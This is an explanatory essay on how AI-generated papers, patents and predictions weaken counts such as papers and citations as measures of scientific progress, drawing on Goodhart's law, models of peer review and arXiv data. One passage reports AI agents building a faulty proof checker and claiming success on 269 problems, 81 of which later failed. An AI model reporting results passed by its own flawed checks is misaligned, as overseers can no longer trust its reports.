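# Measuring scientific progress when AI mass-produces papers, patents and predictions

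## What is a progress metric, and why does AI put pressure on it?

A progress metric is a countable quantity that people use as a stand-in for scientific progress, such as the number of papers a country's scientists publish in a year. People also use counts of patents, citations, predicted protein structures and proposed drug molecules this way. They need stand-ins because no common unit measures both the discovery that continents move and a new cancer drug. In *Could AI slow science?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the production of research, which is easy to count, from progress, for which they find no clear, objective metric. Their example is plate tectonics. Geologists had previously tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of extra papers on cooling would have amounted to the same advance.

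The people who pay for science still have to count something. Public money funds much of it, and *Publication games*, a paper on research integrity, accepts that it is fair to want to measure what scientists do with the money. Universities use counts to decide whom to hire and promote. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a scientist often needs a certain number of papers to get a job or tenure, and they cite Peter Higgs, a Nobel laureate in physics, who said modern academia would not have thought him productive enough to employ. Governments use the same numbers to compare countries, and forecasters use them to judge whether science is speeding up. Besides total papers and citations, the usual metrics include a journal's impact factor, which is how often other papers cite its average article in a given year, and a researcher's h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the researcher's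 papers have at least *h* citations each.

These numbers had already diverged from progress before AI could write a paper. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, the yearly number of papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by any available measure, held steady or slowed. Output inflation is growth in a count beyond the growth in progress that people take it to show. Its size is hard to establish because every estimate of progress is a stand-in too. One such measure rates a paper as "disruptive" if later papers cite it without also citing its sources. It gives a low rating to the paper on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose creators won a Nobel Prize for it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge these flaws, but they think it very clear that progress has fallen relative to the money and people going in, and less clear what has happened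 to its overall pace.

### A century in a decade

Forecasts about AI have made the choice of metric matter more, because the boldest are stated in years of progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", not from 2024. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks.

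Amodei would look for major discoveries and for changes in people's health. The discoveries he has in mind are mostly tools, such as CRISPR, which edits genes, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms immune cells to attack cancer. He guesses that biologists make about one a year, that together these discoveries drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that powerful AI could multiply their rate by ten or more. This count is subjective because there is no official list of major discoveries, and someone hoping to find ten in a year probably could.

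Health is a firmer measure. Amodei notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. If a century of that decline happened in ten years, the rates would fall by about 18% a year, which would be visible in any national cancer registry. But health outcomes arrive late. Amodei also expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years, and admits in a footnote that the world might not know this had happened within the 5 to 10 years his forecast covers.

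The philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse make a wider claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will more likely than not drive a century of technological progress, across all fields together, in less than a decade. They start with a list of the last century's achievements, from quantum theory to penicillin, but when they calculate they switch to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Their model is a standard one from growth economics:

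growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 3/4, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, as it roughly has, productivity growth settles at λ × 4% ÷ β, or 1.25% a year. A "century" is a hundred years at that pace, which multiplies productivity by about 3.5. To achieve the same increase in ten years, productivity would have to grow by about 13% a year.

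In the same model, making progress ten times faster at once requires research effort to jump by a factor of 10^(1/λ), about 21.5. To hold that speed while ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year, which is another factor of 29 over ten years and brings the total increase to a little over 600-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort. In the model, this produces more than 300 years of progress.

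This large margin depends on thinking being able to replace everything else in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this objection themselves. Laboratories need equipment and people to run it, and some experiments, such as drug trials, have to run one after another. They reply that AI could design far better experiments, reuse old data, and replace some physical tests with simulations. But a footnote, which they credit to Phil Trammell, weakens their argument. If research tasks that can run side by side get used up, so that progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, even the ten-million-fold increase yields growth of just under 20% a year. That is not far above what their tenfold speed-up requires, even before the model allows for ideas getting harder to find. At that point, they write, "the case no longer seems clear".

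After the same ten years, one of these similar-sounding forecasts could be true and the other false. MacAskill and Moorhouse average over all of technology, and they say their century of progress could arrive without any progress in medicine, provided that mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on reasoning or simulation moved fast enough. Amodei forecasts a century of progress in medicine itself.

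Neither forecast counts papers, and both would take years to score. People who want an answer sooner will look at whatever can be counted now, and even careful writers do this. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, convert a count of AlphaFold's predictions into years of experimental work. They estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match what AlphaFold produced in one year. They rightly note that AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's final shape, and that experiments allow a finer analysis of properties that matter for drugs.

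### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about stand-in measures comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, economists had found steady relationships between the amount of money in circulation and the rest of the economy, and central banks began to set policy by them. The relationships then broke down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdowns were in the quantities officials had picked as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he stated as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He later called this a humorous, throwaway line, in a recollection reprinted in a 2018 blog post titled *goodharts law*. The remark is easiest to find in print in a chapter by Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*.

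The law is now best known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, a paper on European law and recommender systems, gives both wordings and explains that they hold because people change their behaviour in response to the measure. A researcher whose job depends on a publication list, for example, will work to improve the list.

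Campbell's law is named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell. In the version quoted in Language Log's *Tortured phrases, LLMs, and Goodhart's Law*, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart was concerned that a number stops being informative, while Campbell was concerned that the schools, police forces or laboratories behind the number get worse as well.

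Scientific publishing showed this pattern well before AI. *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2019) draws on a database of more than 120 million papers, and mostly uses some 22 million that had a permanent identifier and at least five references. The average paper had 1.41 authors in 1900 and 4.51 in 2014. Average length fell from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014. Researchers who started in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers in their first ten years, while those who started in 2000 published 4.05. The share of papers with self-citations rose from 3.67% in 1950 to 8.29% in 2014. Journal rankings also lost meaning, since by 2016 the journals in the top quarter published 51.3% of all journal papers.

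Shorter papers with more authors are what we would expect if researchers were chasing publication counts, but they don't prove that researchers were doing so. Some author lists have grown because experiments have grown, as with the paper on the first detection of gravitational waves, which has over a thousand authors. Fire and Guestrin also report that 72.1% of papers from 2009 had no citations after five years, excluding self-citations, but that figure includes news items and letters. Among papers with at least five references, the share was 25.6% and had been falling.

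Two other studies they cite support this reading. Fanelli and Larivière followed more than 40,000 researchers and found that, when each paper's credit is split among its co-authors, individual publication rates had not risen overall and had mostly declined. Much of the apparent gain in productivity therefore came from co-authorship. In surveys by Fong and Wilhite, with over 12,000 responses, most researchers disapproved of manipulating metrics, but many felt pressure to do it.

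AI adds a second way for the link between a metric and progress to break, even when nobody is under pressure or acting in bad faith. A paper count was informative partly because papers took a lot of work to produce. If a competent paper took months, a hundred papers meant at least that people had done a good deal of work. When AI can produce a competent paper without those months of work, the count no longer shows this.

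### From candidate to benefit

It helps to set out the steps between an idea and its use, because each count belongs to one of them. A candidate is a proposed result that nobody has tested yet. It becomes a validated finding when it passes a test able to show it false, such as an experiment, a replication, a trial or a checked proof. Independent uptake is its use by people who have no stake in it. A cancer drug might go through the steps like this:

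| Step | What happens | What people can count |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Software proposes a molecule that might stop a tumour growing | Molecules in a database |
| Published claim | The company describes it in a paper or a patent application | Papers, applications |
| Validated finding | A trial that could have shown the drug useless shows that it works | Successful trials |
| Independent uptake | Doctors outside the company prescribe it | Prescriptions |
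| Benefit | Patients live longer | Death rates |

The steps do not always happen in this order. Companies often patent a molecule years before its trials, and a mathematician can have a computer check a proof before anyone else sees it. But in most sciences the steps get slower and more expensive towards the bottom of the table, and the familiar progress metrics are near the top.

The second row uses four terms. A preprint is a paper posted online before any journal has reviewed it. In peer review, a journal asks other specialists to judge a paper before deciding whether to publish it. A patent application is an inventor's request to a government office for exclusive rights over an invention. A patent grant is the office's decision, after examining the application, to give those rights for a limited time. Peer reviewers and patent examiners filter out a lot, but they don't normally repeat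 the experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that reviewers don't usually look at a paper's code either, even when most of the research was done in code.

AI has made the top two rows very cheap. For example, in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, gave groups of AI agents (language models that use tools and work in a loop) a short description of a field, access to its literature, and an instruction to make progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks the agents produced material for 45 papers in five theoretical areas, 22 of them complete drafts, along with 8 proposed programmes of laboratory experiments in catalysis. The subscriptions cost 800 dollars a month. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than 15,000 dollars, or roughly 300 dollars for each paper or proposal.

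Somebody then has to check the output. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume three working days for each of the 53 items, though they suspect that is too short. At that rate, the checking would take about 160 days, or more than seven months of full-time work for one person. Three days of a specialist's time costs several times 300 dollars. When they published, they had reviewed only part of the output and had found no major scientific error in that part. Until somebody checks the rest, 45 is a count of candidates.

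One episode from their runs shows how much a count can depend on the test behind it. The agents built a program that computes guaranteed limits on the answers to certain optimisation problems, together with a checker for the guarantees, and reported success on 269 of 289 standard problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checker accepted steps it should have rejected. With the checker corrected, 188 of the original results still passed, and a new run raised the total to 203. None of the rejected limits turned out to be false, but their proofs were not valid.

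The audit also shows that AI can do some of the checking, and it may do a great deal in fields where a computer can verify results. Elsewhere, the lower rows of the table depend on physical processes that take time. Amodei, who is very hopeful about AI in biology, writes that animal experiments can take months and human ones years or even decades. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, which he considers fast by the usual standard. Nobody has yet run any of the experiments in the 8 catalysis programmes.

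A field's validation capacity is the number of candidates it can properly test in a given time, and there are signs that this has already become the constraint. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. Of those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking what it produced. The figure is self-reported, and most of these scientists still save time overall. The more serious problem, which Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, is in publishing itself. Every journal assumes that an author has checked the work and answers for it before reviewers take a second look, but an author who produces more in a month than one person can read in half a year has not done that first check.

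## How does cheap output break the link between a count and progress?

A finished paper used to be evidence of quality as well as effort, because it took months of work. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) calls the written paper "proof of work" and argues that readers long took a fluent, well-structured manuscript as a sign of good research but no longer can. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) describe the labor-intensive manuscript as a sign, though a weak one, of selectivity as well as effort. A researcher with time for only three papers a year has to pick three ideas, but one with time for thirty can write up nearly all of their ideas, including those they would once have dropped.

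### Effort as a signal

Economists call this kind of demanding action a signal. It separates strong researchers from weak ones only if it is harder for the weak ones. Suppose a researcher will spend up to ten months on a good publication. A strong researcher can produce a sufficiently ambitious paper in six months, while a weak one needs fourteen. Only the strong researcher writes one, so an editor who receives it learns something about its author. If AI halves both times, the weak researcher needs seven months and writes one too. The editor could separate the two again by demanding papers twice as ambitious, but reviewers would then need longer to check each one.

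*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this dilemma in peer review. The editor can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good its author is, and allocates reviewers' time by the best possible rule. Past a certain point, making papers easier to produce stops adding to the knowledge that reviewers verify, and can reduce it. Reviewers volunteer time according to how much they expect their reviews to contribute, so they do less as the average paper they receive gets worse. In the model, making papers easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge if editors could observe quality directly.

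Achim does not test the model on data, but he cites figures from a large journal submission system. Invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, and the share accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. If invitations only slightly more than doubled, people agreed to about as many reviews as before.

Readers who can't check every paper need another way to decide what to believe, such as the author's reputation. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models a reader who can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it unchecked. The reader knows the author's reputation, defined as the probability that the author's papers are correct. Using a correct result gains the reader *V*, using a wrong one loses *D*, and checking reduces the payoff by *c*. Checking is then worthwhile only for authors whose reputation lies between *c*/*V* and 1 − *c*/*D*. With *V* = 1, *D* = 2 and *c* = 0.2, the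 reader checks authors with reputations from 20% to 90%. As more papers compete for the same attention, *c* rises. At *c* = 0.5 the range narrows to 50% to 75%. Once *c* reaches two-thirds, the reader stops checking, trusts authors with reputations above two-thirds, and ignores the rest.

Reputation already has a large effect on how referees judge papers. In an experiment by Huber and colleagues, which Kuhle cites, 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it carried only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, compared with 65% when it carried only the name of its junior co-author.

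### Four variants of Goodhart's law

One way a metric can fail is by no longer signaling effort. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal *G* but can only observe a metric *M*, and selects or rewards whatever scores high on *M*.

In the regressional variant, *M* is *G* plus random noise. Anything with a very high score probably has a high *G*, but it has probably been lucky too, so its *G* will on average be lower than its score. This happens with any inexact metric, and searching widely makes it worse. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) shows this for a researcher who runs many independent analyses where there is no real effect and reports the best one. The best result typically lies 2.3 standard deviations above zero with 100 analyses, 3.1 with 1,000, and 4.8 with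 a million. Many fields accept about 2 as a discovery. An AI agent can try thousands of analyses, where a person might try twenty.

The extremal variant occurs when a relationship that held in the ordinary range breaks down far outside it. For paper counts, the relevant range is the size of the field. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, estimate that 49% of papers disrupt earlier work when a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, but only 13% do when it publishes 100,000. An estimate of new ideas per paper based on small fields would therefore be far too high for large ones, and AI may push fields past any size yet observed.

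Causal Goodhart happens when a regulator changes a metric in a way that does not affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' test scores, which does not improve their learning. A science ministry that bought every laboratory a tool for drafting papers would risk the same mistake, because people with findings usually write papers, but writing papers is a much less reliable way to produce findings. AI can similarly improve a paper's writing without improving the research. Editors used to be able to treat the writing as a clue to the research, because careful researchers tended to write carefully. Achim cites evidence that among AI-assisted manuscripts, the old link between sophisticated writing and successful publication has reversed.

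The adversarial variant needs other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example, possibly a legend, is that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A recent scientific example involves NHANES, a US government survey of health and nutrition whose data are open to everyone. An author can pick one factor and one disease, test whether they are associated, and write up the result. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) reported large numbers of such papers and warned that paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made papers, could easily adopt the method.

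Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report four papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by 9 October. Many of these papers repeat one another. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* reports that the number of papers testing the same factor against the same outcome as another paper rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. Suchak and colleagues suggest that AI tools and paper mills drove part of the increase, though the counts alone can't show how much. The publishers PLOS and Frontiers have stopped considering studies based on the survey's data alone.

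A metric that fails in these ways can become useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the metric is wildly wrong. A fabricated paper with a spectacular result, for example, creates a very large gap between metric and goal. If such gaps are common enough, the items with the highest scores may be mostly the ones with the largest errors, and choosing by score can leave the regulator worse off.

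### The share of findings that are true

To estimate the damage, one needs to know how many published findings are true. The standard formula comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*:

PPV = (1 − β)*R* ÷ (*R* − β*R* + α)

PPV, or positive predictive value, is the share of positive findings that are true. *R* is the number of true ideas that a field tests for each false one, so the base rate is *R*/(*R* + 1). The test's power, 1 − β, is the chance that a true idea passes. The chance that a false idea passes is α, which most researchers set at 5%.

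Ioannidis applies the formula to a study of 100,000 gene variants, about ten of which affect the risk of schizophrenia. With a power of 60%, the study should pick up six of the ten, along with about 5,000 variants that have no effect. A finding that only just passes the significance threshold has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being true. He also adds a term *u* for bias, the share of would-be negative results that researchers report as positive. If *u* is 10%, the chance drops to about 4 in 10,000.

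AI can make the number of significant results a poor measure of progress in almost any field. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the example of an automated system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight at the 5% level. It would get about 100 significant results even if every hypothesis were false.

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, noted that the formula becomes much simpler in odds:

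odds that a finding is true = *R* × (1 − β)/α

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a test with 80% power and a 5% threshold, it is 16. Kamitani and Shirakawa use the same ratio for any judgement that a result looks convincing, whether or not anyone has run a statistical test:

Λ = chance that a true result looks convincing ÷ chance that a false result looks convincing

Most true results look convincing, so Λ depends mainly on how often false results do too. If false results look convincing as often as true ones, Λ is 1, and the share of convincing results that are true equals the base rate. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative AI pushes Λ towards 1 because its developers train it to produce outputs that people find plausible, without directly requiring those outputs to be true.

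People also misjudge Λ. Kamitani and Shirakawa, who work on reconstructing what a person saw from a brain scan, call the size of this mistake phantom evidence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the believed and the actual Λ. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that such a system produces a convincing picture, and an observer assumes it could have produced any of a million pictures. The observer then puts the chance of a false match at one in a million. But if the image generator mostly produces variations on 50 typical pictures, the chance is one in 50. If a true reconstruction has a 90% chance of looking convincing, the observer believes Λ is 900,000 when it is 45. If the researchers made 20 independent attempts and showed only the best, the chance of a false match rises to 33% and Λ falls to 2.7. The believed value is then about 330,000 times the actual one.

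A harder test helps judges tell true reconstructions from false ones, but sharper pictures do not, because the generator can make a false reconstruction just as sharp. In another of their illustrations, judges find 95% of true reconstructions and 90% of false ones realistic, so Λ, the ratio of the two rates, is only 1.06. If the judges must instead use the reconstruction to pick the real picture out of 100, they succeed about 90% of the time with true reconstructions and about 1% with false ones, so Λ is about 90.

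Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed with Ioannidis that more claims are false than many people suspect. But they objected that his argument is partly circular, because no study in his model can provide more than modest evidence. Their objection is a reason to read a ratio such as 16 as an average over all results that pass a test. A result that clears the threshold by a wide margin deserves more credit.

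### A worked example

Suppose a field tests 1,000 ideas a year, a fifth of them true. Its usual test passes 80% of true ideas and 5% of false ones, so 160 true ideas and 40 false ones pass. The field publishes all 200 as findings, 80% of which are true. It can also check 200 findings a year properly, for example by repeating each experiment on a much larger scale, and for simplicity these checks never err. The field therefore checks every finding it publishes and confirms 160 a year.

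Now AI raises the number of ideas to 10,000, of which 4% are true. People had already picked the most promising ideas, so the additional 9,000 contain only 200 true ones. The test passes 320 of the 400 true ideas and 480 of the 9,600 false ones. The field publishes 800 findings, 40% of them true. It can still check only 200, chosen at random, so it confirms 80. The paper count has quadrupled, the number of true findings has doubled, and the number of confirmed findings has halved.

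| | Before AI | With AI, 4% of ideas true | With AI, 20% of ideas true | With AI, 4% true, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True ideas | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Published findings | 200 | 800 | 2,000 | about 330 |
| True findings | 160 | 320 | 1,600 | 320 |
| Share of findings true | 80% | 40% | 80% | 97% |
| Confirmed with 200 checks | 160 | 80 | 160 | about 194 |

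The fall to 4% is an assumption. If AI's ideas were as good as the old ones, the field would publish 1,600 true findings a year and still confirm only 160. The paper count would then be an accurate guide, because papers and true findings would both have grown tenfold. Someone who looked only at confirmed findings would see no progress.

The last column keeps the poor ideas but improves the test, so that it passes only 0.1% of false ideas. About ten false ideas and 320 true ones now pass. The likelihood ratio is 800, and 97% of findings are true before anyone rechecks them. A computer that checks formal proofs comes close to such a test. Most laboratory sciences have nothing similar, and bias makes their tests less accurate than their nominal error rates imply. If the bias *u* is 10%, the likelihood ratio of the usual test drops from 16 to under 6. In the 4% case, the field would then publish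 1,720 findings, 19% of them true, and would confirm 38.

Random checking is a pessimistic assumption, because editors and scientists try to pick out promising papers. To get back to 160 confirmed findings in the 4% case, they would have to raise the odds that a checked paper is true from 2:3 to 4:1, which means a quick screen would have to let true findings through six times as often as false ones. In Achim's and Kuhle's models, such screening gets harder when anyone can produce an ambitious, well-written paper.

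Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed that repeating the usual test also raises the share of findings that are true. They cite a survey in which only 6 of the 166 gene–disease associations that researchers had studied three or more times replicated consistently. Running all 800 findings in the example through the usual test again would take 800 more tests. In that case, 256 true findings and 24 false ones would pass, and the share true would rise to 91%.

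Findings that nobody checks pile up. In the 4% case, 600 a year go unchecked, and 360 of those are false. Kamitani and Shirakawa apply Little's law from queueing theory, under which the number of items in a system equals their arrival rate times the average time they stay. If a false finding survives ten years before somebody refutes it, about 3,600 will be in circulation at any time.

The base rate may also fall when checks are scarce. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) defines the chance that anyone checks a claim as the field's checking capacity divided by the capacity needed to check every claim, capped at 1. In the example, it falls from 1 to a quarter. Researchers in the model divide their effort between making a claim true and making it look good, and looking good is rewarded only when nobody checks. Once checks are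 rare enough and polish takes little enough effort, researchers do best by spending no effort on truth. The model leaves out that most scientists care whether they are right, but the same pressure would affect the least scrupulous first.

### The attention argument

The example also assumes that a field uses a true finding once somebody has confirmed it. Chu and Evans argue that a very large field may fail to notice it. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to famous papers as a shortcut, so authors have a reason to stay close to those papers. New ideas also interfere with one another. Chu and Evans compare this to a pile of sand. If grains fall one at a time, a single grain can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if someone pours the sand quickly, many small slides disrupt one another and none spreads far.

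In a study of 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers changed much less from year to year when the field was larger. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next year's rose from 0.25 to 0.74 as a field grew from 1,000 to 100,000 papers a year. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers collected 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

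Chu and Evans give good evidence that large fields concentrate their attention, but weaker evidence that these fields slow down. They estimate that 8.8% of papers rank among the most disruptive 5% when a field publishes 1,000 a year, against 0.6% when it publishes 100,000. That is about 88 highly disruptive papers a year in the small field and about 600 in the large one. Output inflation is severe, since a hundredfold increase in papers came with only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, but their number still rose. Chu and Evans found that field size had an effect beyond the passage of time, though they say they cannot rule out other causes. The disruption measure also depends on citation habits, which Narayanan and Kapoor point out may have changed.

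Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to AI, comparing faster paper production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. They expect AI to make it easier to chase paper counts and to worsen the unequal distribution of attention. A later study by Evans and co-authors fits this view. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* summarises the study as finding that scientists who use AI write many more papers and win promotion sooner, while AI-assisted research clusters on a smaller set of topical questions. These associations do not establish that AI caused the narrowing.

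One objection is that true findings doubled in the worked example even in the bad case, and a field with twice as many true findings is better off if it has some way to find them. The attention argument takes the limits of human readers as given. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which carries a copy of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, made the related objection that the essay is about AI like the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts it answers are about very different future systems.

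### Can AI do the reading and checking?

AI can read far more papers than any person, and it need not rely on fame as a shortcut. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use AI to find errors in published papers. You et al. want journals to use AI to audit papers by running code and inspecting evidence.

In Kuhle's model, readers start checking a wider range of authors again, including unknown ones, if AI reduces the attention needed to check a paper proportionally faster than the effort needed to write one. In his illustration, the attention needed falls twice as fast as the effort, and readers can check every paper by the time the effort has halved. Achim similarly finds that better checking technology increases verified knowledge.

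But AI checkers may make the same mistakes as AI authors. Kuhle considers a yes-or-no question on which careful papers are each independently right 80% of the time, while other papers copy an AI's answer. When the AI is wrong, a summary that reports the majority view is correct only if the copied papers make up less than 37.5% of the total. If an AI referee also accepts only half of the papers that disagree with it, the limit falls to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of them, the summary repeats the AI's error even when no papers copied its answer.

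Adding AI reviewers helps little if their errors are correlated. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for repeated evidence, under which any number of reviews with a correlation of 0.1 between them provides at most as much evidence as ten independent reviews. They conclude that an AI judge adds no evidence if it sees only how a result looks. It can be a useful screen if it comes from a different family of models and has information that the author's system could not control, such as reference answers or fresh data.

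Fresh data often have to come from a laboratory. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that as the cost of producing a hypothesis approaches zero, the cost of testing it physically will probably stay the same without major investment, so the backlog will move to the laboratory. In the worked example, the field would have to go from 200 to 400 checks a year just to confirm as many findings as it did before AI. Faster reading will not make that possible if each check is an animal experiment that takes months.

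## How far has AI inflated the number of scientific papers?

One of the longest records of scientific output comes from arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields post preprints. It received 9,869 new papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The monthly count took eight years to double, growing about 10% a year, then almost doubled again in two years, growing about 40% a year.

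Volunteer moderators check that each paper in this count is on topic and meets scholarly standards, but they do not referee it. On arXiv's statistics page, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), total submissions up to March 2026 equal the number of articles available to read, apart from 2,431 imported from elsewhere. The count therefore seems to exclude rejected papers, and the moderators' workload has probably grown faster than the count.

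A simple count of papers can mislead if it uses the wrong date. In early 2026 Woit reported in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, a post on a physics blog, that papers in theoretical high-energy physics seemed to have roughly doubled around December 2025. His searches sorted papers by the date of their latest revision, so revised papers were counted later than they first appeared. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, had an AI agent rerun the searches by original date, and Woit then put the increase at about 13%. arXiv's monthly totals avoid this error because they count only new papers.

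### Output per scientist after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best-known study of what followed is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). It draws on 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 676,000 from SSRN, a server for the social sciences, law and the humanities, and 221,000 from bioRxiv, a server for biology.

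Kusumegi and her co-authors inferred who used AI from the wording of abstracts. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word occurred in the two versions. They classed a later abstract as AI-assisted if its mix of words was close enough to that of the rewritten ones, and treated the month of an author's first such abstract as the month that author adopted AI. They then compared each adopter's monthly output before and after that date with the output of similar authors whose abstracts never showed signs of AI. They left out the core fields of AI research, which were growing fast for other reasons.

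After they started using AI, authors posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these increases. People choose when to start using AI, and some may start because they have several papers to write up.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a more specific problem in how the study dates adoption. The study treats an author's first flagged abstract as the start of adoption and uses the month before it as the baseline. That month cannot contain a flagged abstract, and months without one tend to be months with few papers. If the detector were useless and flagged one abstract in five at random, and an author's papers arrived at random, output in the baseline month would on average be 20% below normal. Normal output afterwards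 would then look like a 25% increase.

Renault and his co-authors rebuilt the arXiv part of the study and found a rise of about 43%. When they replaced the detector with a rule that flagged abstracts containing an ordinary word such as "data" or "paper", the rise was about 45%. Flagging at random gave about 35%. The real detector gave about 12% when run on the years 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT was available.

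In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the problem is real and try to measure it. Its size depends on how often the detector flags a paper. Their detector flagged 14.7% of papers at its normal setting and 5.4% at a stricter one. Compared with random flags at the same rates, output after adoption was still about 13% higher at the normal setting and 20% higher at the strict one. In a second test, the output of authors flagged in 2023 was 17% to 25% higher in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, though this comparison has no control group. A third test, which by design understates any effect, gave about 7%. The second and third tests both gave roughly zero on data from before ChatGPT.

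The gain on arXiv was therefore probably between 7% and 25%, well below the original estimate of 36%, and it is still only an association. The reply does not repeat these tests for bioRxiv or SSRN. The data also end in June 2024, before AI agents could do much of a research project by themselves.

The dispute does not affect the study's other main result, which concerns writing quality. Kusumegi and her co-authors scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether the preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

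### The break of 2026

If a fifth of authors each wrote 15% more, the total number of papers would rise by only 3%, which is hard to see in a count that already grows by 8% or 9% a year. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, looked for such a rise in arXiv's monthly totals without trying to detect AI text. He fitted a growth trend to the totals since 2010, adjusting for the season and the number of weekdays in each month, and searched for dates when the growth rate changed.

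He found two such dates after the pandemic. The first was in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and the change came entirely from computer science, where papers grew by 24% a year because so many people had begun to study AI. Outside computer science, growth stayed at about 8% a year until late 2025, close to its historical rate, and he could detect no effect from chatbots over that period.

The second change came between December 2025 and February 2026, a few months after AI companies released models that could work alone on long tasks. From December 2025 to September 2026, the number of papers outside computer science was 17% above its earlier trend, and the number in mathematics was 27% above. The categories for AI research, which had driven the earlier growth, did not grow any faster.

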